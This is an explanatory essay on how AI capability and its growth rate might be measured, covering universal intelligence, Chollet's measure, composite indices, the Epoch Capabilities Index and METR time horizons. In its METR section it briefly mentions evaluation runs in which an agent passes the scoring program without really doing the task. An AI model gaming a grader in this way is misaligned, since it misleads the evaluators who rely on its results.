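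The generalist scores 0.6/4 + 0.5/16 + 0.1/1,024, or about 0.181. The chess program scores about 0.032, of which its perfect chess contributes less than 0.001. Legg and Hutter accept this kind of result. They expect Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, to score lower than a very basic program that records which actions have led to rewards, because Deep Blue can't exploit even trivial patterns outside chess.

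In *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, Alexander (2019) objects that under this weighting, environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine an agent's score, even though almost all environments are more complex. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The weighting is also a problem for forecasts of recursive self-improvement, because AI research is a very complicated environment. A machine could go from useless to superb at it and barely change its score, unless it also improved in simple environments.

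### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. Suppose a second reference machine has the rules of chess built in, so that chess takes 2 bits, the alternating game 6 and the coin game 8. The agents behave as before, but the generalist now scores 0.036 and the chess program 0.252. The chess program's score was less than a fifth of the generalist's and is now about seven times as high.

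Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change in this way. Switching machines can lengthen a program by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of the program that makes one machine imitate the other. In this example, lengths change by at most 8 bits, which would be trivial for a large file but can change a weight by a factor of up to 256. Legg and Hutter expected the choice between simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents.

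*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much the choice of reference machine can matter in the worst case. It considers AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on a given reference machine. Leike and Hutter construct an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. They then choose a second reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight. The AIXI defined for the original machine scores at most 0.001 on the second, while an agent that starts differently can score at least 0.999. They also prove that a suitable choice of machine can bring any computable agent, even one that does nothing, as close as you like to the top score. They call the measure, which Hutter helped to invent, "entirely subjective".

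Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a "natural" machine that would exclude rigged ones like these. One could require that the machine and some standard machine can each imitate the other with a short program, but, as Leike and Hutter point out, someone must then choose the standard machine. Giving every environment equal weight does not solve the problem either. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved a "no free lunch" theorem for a finite version of the measure, and theorems of this type show that all agents do equally well on average if no environment counts for more than any other.

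### Tests that someone can run

Even if everyone agreed on the machine, nobody could calculate the score exactly, because no general method can prove that a program for an environment is the shortest one. Legg and Hutter therefore present their formula as a definition and suggest estimating the score by testing agents in randomly generated environments.

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, estimate the measure by sampling programs from a simple reference machine. Random sampling can weight the programs automatically. If a coin flip decides each bit, any particular 4-bit program has a 1 in 16 chance of being drawn, and longer programs have a smaller chance, so a plain average of the agent's rewards gives more weight to short programs. The estimate still depends on the choice of reference machine.

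José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe designed a test that machines, people and animals could all take. It adapts to the test-taker's level, and the examiner can stop it at any time, though the result is more accurate the longer it runs. *An architecture for the evaluation of intelligent systems* (2011), a student project that built part of the software, names apes, humans and machines as the intended test-takers. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) describes trials of prototypes on AI algorithms and humans. According to *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013), the results showed that the prototype "does not measure intelligence properly", but did not show that it was unsuitable for some kinds of agent.

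That paper also explains that a universal test would have to set exactly the same task for every agent but give each kind of agent its own interface. A bat might receive the signals as echoes, a person as pictures and a language model as text. If the bat does badly, the examiner has to work out whether it failed to solve the problem or failed to perceive it.

### A score that can't pass 1

Universal intelligence lies strictly between 0 and 1, so it cannot grow exponentially for long. The generalist's score of 0.181 could double fewer than two and a half times before reaching 1. If only the three toy environments counted, perfect play would score 0.313, less than double the generalist's score.

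The upper limit on scores is a property of the scale, as it was for the earlier chain of machines that never reached 200, so it doesn't show that progress must stop. If T is AIXI's score, the highest possible, then replacing each score Υ with 1/(T − Υ) removes the limit. But this assumes that halving the shortfall, T − Υ, always doubles intelligence. Suppose an agent halves its shortfall each time it masters environments one bit more complex, and does this once a year. Its intelligence grows exponentially on the new scale but linearly when measured in bits of complexity, and the definition gives no reason to prefer either measure.

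The rescaling has two further problems. First, nobody can compute T, and using 1 in its place would bring back a ceiling, because T is less than 1. Second, an agent's score on the new scale could grow without limit even if the agent learns nothing. Leike and Hutter note that an agent can do well just by memorising a list of what AIXI would do for some number of initial steps. A long enough list brings the agent's original score as close to T as you like, so longer lists could raise its rescaled score without limit, although nobody knows how to compute them.

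### Hibbard's unbounded hierarchy

In 2011 Bill Hibbard proposed a measure of intelligence with no ceiling, which Alexander and Hibbard (2021) restate and revise in *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate*. The agent plays a game against a program called an evader. In each round both choose 0 or 1 at the same time, and the agent wins if the digits match. The agent has *learned* the evader if it wins every round from some point onwards. An evader with enough computing time could simulate the agent and pick the opposite digit, so evaders allowed more computing time are harder to learn.

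Hibbard sorted evaders into levels by how fast their running time may grow as the game goes on. An agent's score is the highest level at which it learns every evader. For each level there is an agent that reaches it, so finite scores have no upper limit.

The scale is very coarse, though. The levels come from a somewhat arbitrary list of functions, so the step from one level to the next is a poor measure of how much harder the evaders get, and a rise from level 4 to level 8 is not a doubling in any useful sense. An agent scores zero if there is any evader at the lowest level that it can't learn, however many others it beats. Agents that beat every level all score infinity. No algorithm can compute the scores, or even decide in general which of two agents has the higher one.

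Alexander and Hibbard's revision uses growth rates directly. For example, an agent could belong to the class n² if it learns every evader whose running time grows no faster than the square of the number of rounds. This is more informative, but the results are classes, so moving from n² to n³ is not a 50% gain.

Alexander and Hibbard also prove that ordinary numbers can't measure growth rates fully. Suppose a scale gives faster-growing functions higher scores and has no upper limit. We can then pick functions that score above 1, above 2, above 3 and so on, and construct another function that outgrows all of them. Its score would have to exceed every whole number, which no ordinary number does. They think the same might be true of intelligence, since there could be an endless series of AIs, each at least one point above the last, and another AI more intelligent than all of them. They therefore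 explore number systems that include infinite quantities.

This argument depends on each step being at least one point. In the chain of machines that score 100, 150, 175 and 187.5, a machine better than all of them could score 200. It is also unclear whether anyone could build an AI that surpasses an endless series of others, and Alexander and Hibbard claim only that the idea is plausible.

### Skill or the ability to acquire it

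In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objects to measuring skill at all, because enough training data or built-in knowledge can make a system skilled at any number of tasks without enabling it to handle new ones. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, taking into account its priors (what it has built in), its experience and how hard it is to generalise to the tasks. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) expresses this as the speed of acquiring skills divided by experience, knowledge and built-in structure.

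Suppose two agents reach the same skill at a new game in the same time, one using 10 units of experience and the other 900. Counting only experience, the first is 90 times as efficient. But if the first began with 90 units of relevant prior knowledge and the second with 100, the totals are 100 and 1,000, and the first is only ten times as efficient. The ratio therefore depends on how one counts prior knowledge. Chollet counts it using algorithmic information theory, the theory of program lengths that also makes universal intelligence uncomputable.

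Chollet's measure can fall while capability rises. A company that trains a model on ten times as much data may get a much more useful model that learned less efficiently. That increase in usefulness may be what matters for recursive self-improvement, but research also involves problems that nobody has solved before, where learning from little experience could be decisive. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. Legg and Hutter make a related point about children, who learn quickly but can do less than adults, so whether a child counts as less intelligent depends on how much time we allow for learning.

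### Weighted composites

A more practical approach is to measure several abilities and combine the scores. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) proposes ten abilities, including planning, memory, coordination and embodiment (the ability to act reliably and safely in the physical world). Each gets a score x between 0 and 1. The overall score is a weighted geometric mean, calculated by raising each x to the power of its weight w, multiplying the results, and taking the Wth root of the product, where W is the total weight. An agent that scores zero on any ability with a positive weight therefore scores zero overall.

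Chojecki gives different weights for different uses. Embodiment has a weight of 0 for software agents, 0.5 out of 10 in general and 1.25 out of 10.95 for robots. A software agent might score 0.7 on everything except embodiment, where it scores 0.1, and a robot might score 0.6 on everything.

| Chojecki's weights for | Software agent | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| General use | 0.64 | 0.60 |
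| Robotics | 0.56 | 0.60 |

The software agent wins under the first two sets of weights and loses under the third. Each set may be sensible for its purpose, but anyone forecasting that an AI will overtake another agent on this index has to fix the weights in advance.

The scale also needs a fixed zero point. Chojecki sets each axis to 0 at a baseline system's performance and to 1 at a target, so choosing a different baseline would change the percentage growth on that axis, as it would for any index.

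To measure self-improvement, Chojecki defines a coefficient κ as the gain in the index per unit of resources spent. If the index rises from 0.50 to 0.54 while the agent spends $1 million, κ is 0.04 per million dollars. Because the index cannot pass 1, κ must eventually fall, even if the agent keeps getting better. Chojecki therefore also measures gains on two unbounded rescalings of the index C. One is the logarithm of the odds, log(C/(1 − C)), and the other is −log(1 − C), which he calls "surprisal". He considers both defensible, but they can disagree about whether progress is speeding up. Suppose equal amounts of spending take the index from 0.1 to 0.2 to 0.3:

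| Scale | First gain | Second gain | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index itself | 0.10 | 0.10 | Steady |
| Log odds | 0.81 | 0.54 | Slowing |
| Surprisal | 0.12 | 0.13 | Speeding up |

One of Chojecki's optional tests for a "baby AGI" requires progress to be speeding up on the chosen scale, so whether this agent would pass depends on the scale.

Chojecki also offers a proof that a baby AGI that improves fast enough will become superintelligent in finite time. The proof assumes that every ability keeps improving at some minimum rate until it reaches the required level, which is most of what a sceptic would dispute. It also assumes that κ never falls, however many resources the agent uses, which can't be true indefinitely of an index with a maximum of 1. At best the assumptions hold for a while, and only measurements could show whether they hold long enough for the agent to become superintelligent.

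### Whether all agents share one dimension

All these measures are meant to put very different agents in a single order. Perrier describes measurement as a mapping from a relation such as "at least as capable as" to numbers. A single number works only if the relation can order every pair of agents. A bat can catch insects in the dark and a chess engine can beat any person at chess, but neither can do what the other does. To rank them, we have to decide how much each ability should count.

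Leike and Hutter show that this problem is general. They prove that without weights on the environments, no agent is better than any other, meaning that none does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in at least one. Whenever two agents would act differently in some situation, some environment leads them into it and then rewards one forever and punishes the other.

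Defenders of a common dimension can answer that such environments are contrived, and that it doesn't matter if an agent does badly in a world designed to punish it. They can also point to the psychologist Arthur Jensen, quoted by Legg and Hutter, who saw intelligence as a general factor affecting all types of performance. If he is right, averaging over many tasks should reveal it. But evidence for a general factor in people, who have similar brains, doesn't show that the same factor orders people, bats and chess engines. Legg and Hutter don't know where humans would fall on their scale. They suggest that people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

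Chollet defines intelligence relative to a range of tasks, which avoids comparisons between very different kinds of agents. He recommends comparing general AI with humans, where both start with similar built-in knowledge. Under this approach, the question of whether a bat is more intelligent than a language model may have no answer.

*Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues against some critics that talk of superintelligence makes sense even though intelligence isn't one quantity. Animal intelligence isn't one quantity either, yet humans, who have gone to the moon, are plainly far ahead of chimpanzees. AI could open up a similar gap over humans.

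This is a good reply to the claim that superintelligence is impossible or meaningless. When one agent is far ahead on nearly everything people care about, almost any reasonable way of weighting those things gives the same ranking. But a ranking doesn't show how large the gap is, which we would need to know to calculate a growth rate. Nobody can say whether humans are three times or a thousand times as intelligent as chimpanzees, so we can't use the comparison to determine whether AI is progressing exponentially.

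The scale can still support a forecast about a threshold. One of Chojecki's conditions for superintelligence is that an agent beats teams of human experts by a statistically clear margin on at least 95% of the task families in a fixed set. Weighting the abilities differently would not change the result, but someone still has to choose the tasks and decide how to group them, because no agent could win in every computable environment.

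## Building an index from benchmark scores

The Epoch Capabilities Index compares only AI models, using their scores on existing benchmarks. (Anthropic has an internal version, the AECI.) Comparing only AI models avoids most of the trouble with universal measures of intelligence, but models from different years have rarely been tested on the same benchmarks. WinoGrande, a common-sense benchmark from 2019, is too easy to separate today's best models, which would all get nearly everything right, while FrontierMath is too hard to separate the models of 2019, which would all have scored zero.

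Schools have the same problem when students sit different exams. Item response theory deals with it by putting ability and difficulty on one scale, so that half marks on a hard exam can count for more than high marks on an easy one. Most versions make four assumptions, which *Introducing Flexible Monotone Multiple Choice Item Response Theory Models and Bit Scales* (2024) sets out: a single ability lies behind all the answers; once we know that ability, the result on one question doesn't help predict the result on another; the chance of a correct answer rises with ability; and the curve linking ability to the chance of success has the shape the model assumes. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) warns that the second assumption can be doubtful for AI benchmarks. The fourth matters most for measuring a growth rate.

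### From scores to points

The index currently uses 59 benchmarks to score 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, covering about one in five of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

Some scores come from Epoch AI's own tests, and others from public leaderboards or from the companies that built the models. Epoch AI first adjusts them for lucky guesses and faulty questions. Random guessing gets 25% on a test with four options per question, so a score of 25% becomes 0% and 70% becomes 60%. The first version of FrontierMath had an error rate of 43% in its three easier tiers. The highest possible score was therefore 57%, so 28.5% becomes 50%.

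The next step is to fit this formula, which is the Rasch formula with a slope added, to the whole table of scores:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

- C is the model's *capability*.
- D is the benchmark's *difficulty*.
- α is the benchmark's *slope*, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes the difficulty.
- σ is the *logistic function*, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. Statisticians call a curve with this job a *link function*.

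Suppose α = 1. A model that scores 88% on a benchmark is 2 units above it, because σ(2) is 0.88. A model that scores 27% is 1 unit below it, because σ(−1) is 0.27. The two models therefore differ by 3 units.

The same arithmetic can compare models that have no benchmark in common. Model A takes only an easy benchmark and scores 73%, so it is 1 unit above that benchmark. Model B takes only a hard one and scores 50%, so it is level with that benchmark. A third model takes both and scores 50% on the easy one and 12% on the hard one, so the hard benchmark is 2 units above the easy one. Model B is therefore 1 unit above model A.

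But this assumes that both slopes are 1. If the hard benchmark has a slope of 2, the third model's score of 12% implies that the hard benchmark is only 1 unit more difficult than the easy one, and models A and B are equally capable. Results from one shared model aren't enough to determine the slopes, so the method needs many overlapping results.

Ho and colleagues used least squares to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced the scores. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current version, a Bayesian fit that gives a range of plausible values for each of these. Neither version uses release dates or training compute, so a model doesn't get a higher capability estimate just for being newer or larger.

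Benchmark scores alone don't determine the scale's zero or unit. The predicted scores stay the same if we add 5 to every capability and difficulty, or if we double them all and halve the slopes. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. In the original fit by Ho and colleagues, these two models had capabilities of 1.81 and 2.65. If that fit were rescaled to match Epoch AI's two values, one original unit would equal about 24 points, and GPT-4's capability of 1.60 would become 125.

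The pinned models' scores have no uncertainty, so every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o3 a score of 147.1, with a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a score of 144.6, with an interval from 142.6 to 147.3. OpenAI's model is probably more capable, but the overlap between the intervals leaves some doubt.

Other papers set the scale differently. *FrontierCS 2* (2026) adapts the ECI to computer science research, puts the model Kimi K2.7 at 0 and makes ten points equal to one unit of log odds. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) proposes a scale from 0, for ignorance of a subject, to 1, for mastery, so that 0.62 means 62% of mastery. A single score is easier to interpret on this bounded scale, but the scale has a ceiling, as universal intelligence does.

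### The choices behind the number

Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. A broad mixture should capture something more general than any one test, but what counts as general depends on the mixture. If difficult coding benchmarks make up more of the mixture, models that are good at coding move up the index. The trend can then steepen because the index gives more weight to what newer models do best.

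To see how much the choice of benchmarks matters, Ho and colleagues refitted the model 100 times, dropping benchmarks at random each time. The median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, against 0.55 with the full set, and 95% of the rates fell between 0.43 and 0.64. Random drops can't reveal a bias that most of the benchmarks share, though. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) offers a more independent check, because its measure of capability comes from a different set of benchmarks. That measure and the ECI have a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions. The best models improved by 1.24 standard deviations a year on the paper's measure and by 1.16 on the ECI.

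Companies may also tune their models for the benchmarks they advertise. Ho and colleagues found that models scored 0.12 units higher on benchmarks for which leading companies had published results than on other benchmarks. This difference is less than three months of progress at the usual rate and could be due to chance.

Item response theory normally uses answers to individual questions. Ho and colleagues instead treat each benchmark as one large question, because only average scores are available for many benchmarks. This gives the index much wider coverage, but splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence on the index without changing any model's answers.

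Many models can run at several levels of effort, and Epoch AI uses a model's highest score on each benchmark to capture the upper end of what it can do. That suits a forecaster who wants to know what AI could contribute to research if its developers spent freely on running it. But scores are noisy, and the best of ten scores tends to be higher than the best of two, so this choice favours the models that people test most. A fixed setting would remove that advantage, though "high effort" doesn't mean the same thing for every model.

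The fit uses regularisation, which discourages extreme values, mainly because of the hardest benchmarks. When almost every model scores near zero on a benchmark, the scores show that it is hard but not how hard, and an unrestricted fit could give it an absurd difficulty or slope. Ho and colleagues penalised large values. The current version instead assumes that slopes are broadly similar unless the scores indicate otherwise. This makes the results more stable but also changes the distances. Benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones with the penalty, and about twice as steep without it. The difference matters for the disputed acceleration of 2024.

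A stricter rule on overlap makes scores more reliable but leaves out more models. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, where a benchmark separates models well. When Ho and colleagues loosened their own rule, the estimates stayed similar overall, but more models came out much higher or lower than expected.

### How the curve sets the distances

Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, meaning that a gain of 10 points should be equally "impressive" from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150. The benchmark scores can't establish this, because the link function decides how much capability each rise in score represents. Here is the gain in capability for four rises in score, first with the logistic curve and then with a straight line:

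| Rise in score | Logistic curve, slope 1 | Straight line, slope 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 27% to 50% | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 50% to 73% | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 73% to 88% | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 88% to 95% | 1.0 | 0.3 |

If the best models scored 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% in successive years, progress would be steady under the logistic curve but slowing under the straight line. Ho and colleagues tried both on their data, cutting the line off at 0% and 100%, and the two fitted about equally well: the logistic curve accounted for 86.4% of the variation in scores and the line for 86.8%. They had chosen the logistic curve because they expected benchmarks to pass gradually from too hard to too easy.

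The choice matters less than the table suggests because the benchmarks overlap. A model near the top of one benchmark is often near the middle of another, where the logistic curve is almost straight. The overlap helps least with the newest benchmarks, on which most models still score close to zero. Ho and colleagues suspect their method overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks.

The two forms of the Rasch formula, one in θ and one in S, fit the same data equally well. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* explains that any increasing transformation of ability does too, provided that the benchmarks' curves change to match. The ECI gets definite intervals by assuming that all its benchmarks have the same curve, apart from shifting and stretching. This is a strong assumption, because the 59 benchmarks range from chess puzzles to freelance work. It implies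 that on every benchmark, going from 27% to 50% takes as much extra capability as going from 73% to 88%.

### Equal slopes, or no fixed curve

Even if the logistic curve is right, a one-point gain on the ECI changes scores by different amounts on different benchmarks. Epoch AI illustrates this with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21.

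| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A 10-point gain on the index multiplies a model's odds of success by about 2.2 on WeirdML and by about 8 on ARC-AGI. In a Rasch model, all slopes are equal, so the same gain would multiply the odds by the same factor on every benchmark, as it does against every opponent in Elo ratings.

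A Rasch model would also justify reporting only the total number of correct answers, as many benchmarks do, because the total loses no information about ability if the model holds. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses the converse, that if the total contains all the information about ability, the Rasch model must hold. Success on any two questions should then be positively correlated, so a question that better AI models get wrong more often than worse ones may contain an error.

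To build a Rasch version of the ECI, someone would have to keep only benchmarks with nearly equal slopes. Michell's objection to choosing questions for their fit would apply here too, and the resulting scale would still measure only the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly.

Mokken scaling keeps the assumption that more capable models do better on every benchmark, but allows each benchmark's curve to have any rising shape, so the index would not depend on the logistic curve being right. The resulting scale is only ordinal, however. A forecaster could use it to predict when models will reach a given level, but not to calculate the ratio of one growth rate to another.

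### The correlation with simple rank

The ECI has a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' rank order, so replacing each model's score with its rank leaves a graph of progress looking much the same. The scores are spread fairly evenly, so another reasonable link function would probably change the gaps between particular models more than the overall trend.

A correlation of 0.97 is not evidence that the distances are correct. The whole numbers from 1 to 10 have the same correlation with their squares, but the numbers rise by 1 each time, while the steps between the squares grow from 3 to 19. Two scales with a correlation this high could therefore show steady progress on one and a sixfold speedup on the other.

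Rank itself would be a poor measure of the pace of progress, because it depends on how often companies release models. A company that splits one big upgrade into a hundred small releases adds a hundred places to the top of the ranking instead of one, even though the total improvement is the same.

### One dimension or several

Summarising a model in one number makes sense only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI finds that they do, with a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. GPT-2 would score below a model from 2025 on almost any test, so correlations are higher when the models span more years.

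Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for further dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that account for most of the variation. The first component accounts for about half the variation and gives positive weight to every benchmark, so it resembles the ECI. The second is only borderline significant. Models that score high on it are good at agentic tasks, which take many steps on a computer, but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

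The same analysis gives two possible reasons for the large first component. Models might have a single deep ability that makes them better at everything as it improves, or they might have separate abilities that companies improve at the same time because customers want them all. The benchmark scores would look nearly the same in both cases. Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as weak evidence for separate abilities, because Anthropic's work on coding did not make its models exceptional at mathematics.

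The difference matters for recursive self-improvement. If benchmark scores reflect one underlying ability, an AI that gets better at AI research should also get a higher ECI. If they reflect separate abilities, an AI could get much better at research while its ECI barely changed, or its ECI could rise quickly because companies were paying to train it in many other skills.

### Putting people on the scale

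A raw capability score is hard to interpret on its own, so researchers have tried to add human reference points. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* takes human scores from published studies and treats groups of people as if they were models. On this version of the scale, average humans, mostly crowd workers, score 0.55, and skilled generalists, who have advanced education in another field, score 1.54. Domain experts score 2.54 and top performers 4.53, while GPT-5 scores 2.81.

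General-Purpose AI Policy Lab got this sensible order by removing 8 of the 38 benchmarks, including ARC-AGI and WinoGrande, because they are easy for people but have been hard for AI. With all 38, the average human ranked above the domain expert. This happened because average humans had mostly taken common-sense tests, which counted as difficult because AI models struggled with them, while experts had mostly taken hard science exams. When the lab assumed that generalists and experts would score 100% wherever average humans scored more than 90%, most of the expert groups moved back above the average human.

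The human data are also very sparse, with two to four scores for most groups. The position of the top performers depends on the scores of two people, a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, who scored 90% on a mathematics benchmark, and the best player on a geography benchmark.

More data wouldn't remove the conflict between the benchmarks, though it would help. With positive slopes, the ECI formula predicts that the more capable of two test-takers will do better on every benchmark. Most people get nearly everything right on VPCT, a test of visual physics, and do little better than chance on PhD-level science questions. Many models do the reverse, so no pair of capability scores, one for a person and one for such a model, can fit both results.

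In September 2026 the lab replaced the single capability with four abilities. Each benchmark has a positive weight for each ability. The formula adds up the weighted abilities, subtracts the benchmark's difficulty and puts the result through the same logistic curve, so a strong ability can make up for a weak one. The lab also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once, but the fit did not converge.

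Estimating four abilities is difficult when the average test-taker has only about six scores and 94% of the table is empty. At first, repeated runs produced different sets of axes. The lab then assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists on every ability, and committees at least as good as their members. It also assumed that each release in a model family probably improves on the last, and by more if more time has passed. With these assumptions, all ten runs produced the same set of axes. Unlike the ECI, however, this version builds in some of the progress it is meant to measure, which makes it less suitable for testing whether progress has sped up.

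The lab named the axes after the benchmarks that depend on them most:

| Ability | Typical benchmarks | Best models at the end of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, VPCT | Probably above average humans, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Probably above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro | About level with skilled generalists |
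| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Not tested on the benchmarks that define it |

The four axes predicted the scores left out of the fit much better than one axis did. The total log-likelihood of those scores was about 1,000 higher (standard error 33), and the two added assumptions accounted for only about a tenth of the gain. This is strong evidence against putting people and models on a single axis.

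The positions of the human groups are much less certain. Four of the ten runs fitted the scores equally well but placed the human groups differently. In those runs, the best models were below average humans in fluid intelligence and about to pass every human group in agentic capabilities. On the science axis, every model since 2023 ranks above the human groups, probably because models can recall so much across a field. The skilled generalists scored 22% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, where guessing would score 25%.

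An index can therefore place people and models on one scale only if it leaves out the tests on which they differ most. A forecast that AI will reach "human level" on such an index has to specify which people and which benchmarks it means. *FrontierCS 2* avoids this problem by using human solutions only as a standard for each task. Its index depends on whether an AI agent's program beats the human reference solution and by how much, so the reference has no score of its own.

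## Measuring in hours, compute or money

METR also uses people to set a standard for each task, but it records how long they take instead of how well they do. Its measure is therefore in hours, a unit that exists outside the test. Exponential growth is well defined for hours, as it is for compute and money, but it is less clear whether the quantity that grows is intelligence.

The newsletter Understanding AI explains the appeal of measuring tasks by how long they take professionals. Humanity's Last Exam is harder than the older benchmark MMLU, but there is no obvious way to say how much harder. If one task takes professionals ten times as long as another, the difference can at least be reported as a number.

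### From human working time to a time horizon

METR's suite Time Horizon 1.1 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A typical task is to write a function or train a classifier, and a program scores the result. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) and put the typical number of human attempts at about four per task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people finish in one, two and four hours and a fourth gives up, the task counts as two hours long, and the failure has no effect. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no valid measurement and uses an expert's estimate instead.

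AI agents then attempt each of the same tasks six times. An agent here is a model plus a "scaffold", the software that gives it tools and manages its steps. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent passed the scoring program without really doing the task. The calculation doesn't use the agent's own working time, so a two-hour time horizon does not mean that an agent can work alone for two hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

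For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, α is higher for more capable agents, and β sets how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer. The ECI uses the same S-shaped curve but has to infer each benchmark's difficulty from AI scores, whereas METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans.

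Suppose an agent's odds of success halve every time the task gets twice as long, and that it has even odds on four-hour tasks.

| Human time for the task | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 2 hours | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |

This agent has a 50% time horizon of four hours and an 80% time horizon of one hour. If every agent's curve had the same slope, the 80% horizon would be a quarter of the 50% horizon for all of them, and both would double at the same pace. METR finds very similar trends for the two, but they can grow by very different amounts from one model to the next. From Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon rose by about 145% and the 80% horizon by only about 40%.

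The percentages are success rates across a mix of tasks, and the agent's chances on any one task may be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### The doubling time and how far to trust it

METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that the length of task the best models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

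The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler recalculated both, accounting for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable. A systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between one person and another, could make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter, and accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Such errors mostly cancel in the doubling time, because multiplying every horizon by the same number doesn't change their ratios.

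An error that grows with the length of the task would not cancel out. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. Suppose the people who did the eight-hour tasks were twice as fast as those who did the one-hour tasks. The slower group would have needed 16 hours for the longer tasks, so going from the one-hour tasks to these would take four doublings instead of three, and the true doubling time would be a quarter shorter than the measured one.

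Even if human times were measured perfectly, multiplying a task's length by the same factor may not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time lowers an agent's log odds of success equally. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight line with a flexible curve for how difficulty rises with human time, shared by all 26 AI models in their data, and it predicted held-out results more accurately. On their curve, difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, and the curve is close to straight elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A small improvement in a model could take it from one end of the 2-to-30-minute range to the other and look like a large one. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend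 itself, since release dates aren't used to estimate the horizons.

### A steady gain in score, an exponential gain in hours

METR's raw results are percentages of tasks solved. On its suite, a model that solves about 6 percentage points more of the tasks has a time horizon about twice as long. With starting values chosen for illustration, steady progress looks like this:

| Tasks solved | 50% time horizon |
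|---|---|
| 50% | 1 hour |
| 56% | 2 hours |
| 62% | 4 hours |
| 68% | 8 hours |

The left column rises linearly and the right column exponentially. They line up because the suite has a roughly similar number of tasks for each doubling of length. For example, it has about as many tasks between one and two hours long as between two and four. To double its horizon, a model has to solve about the same number of additional tasks each time.

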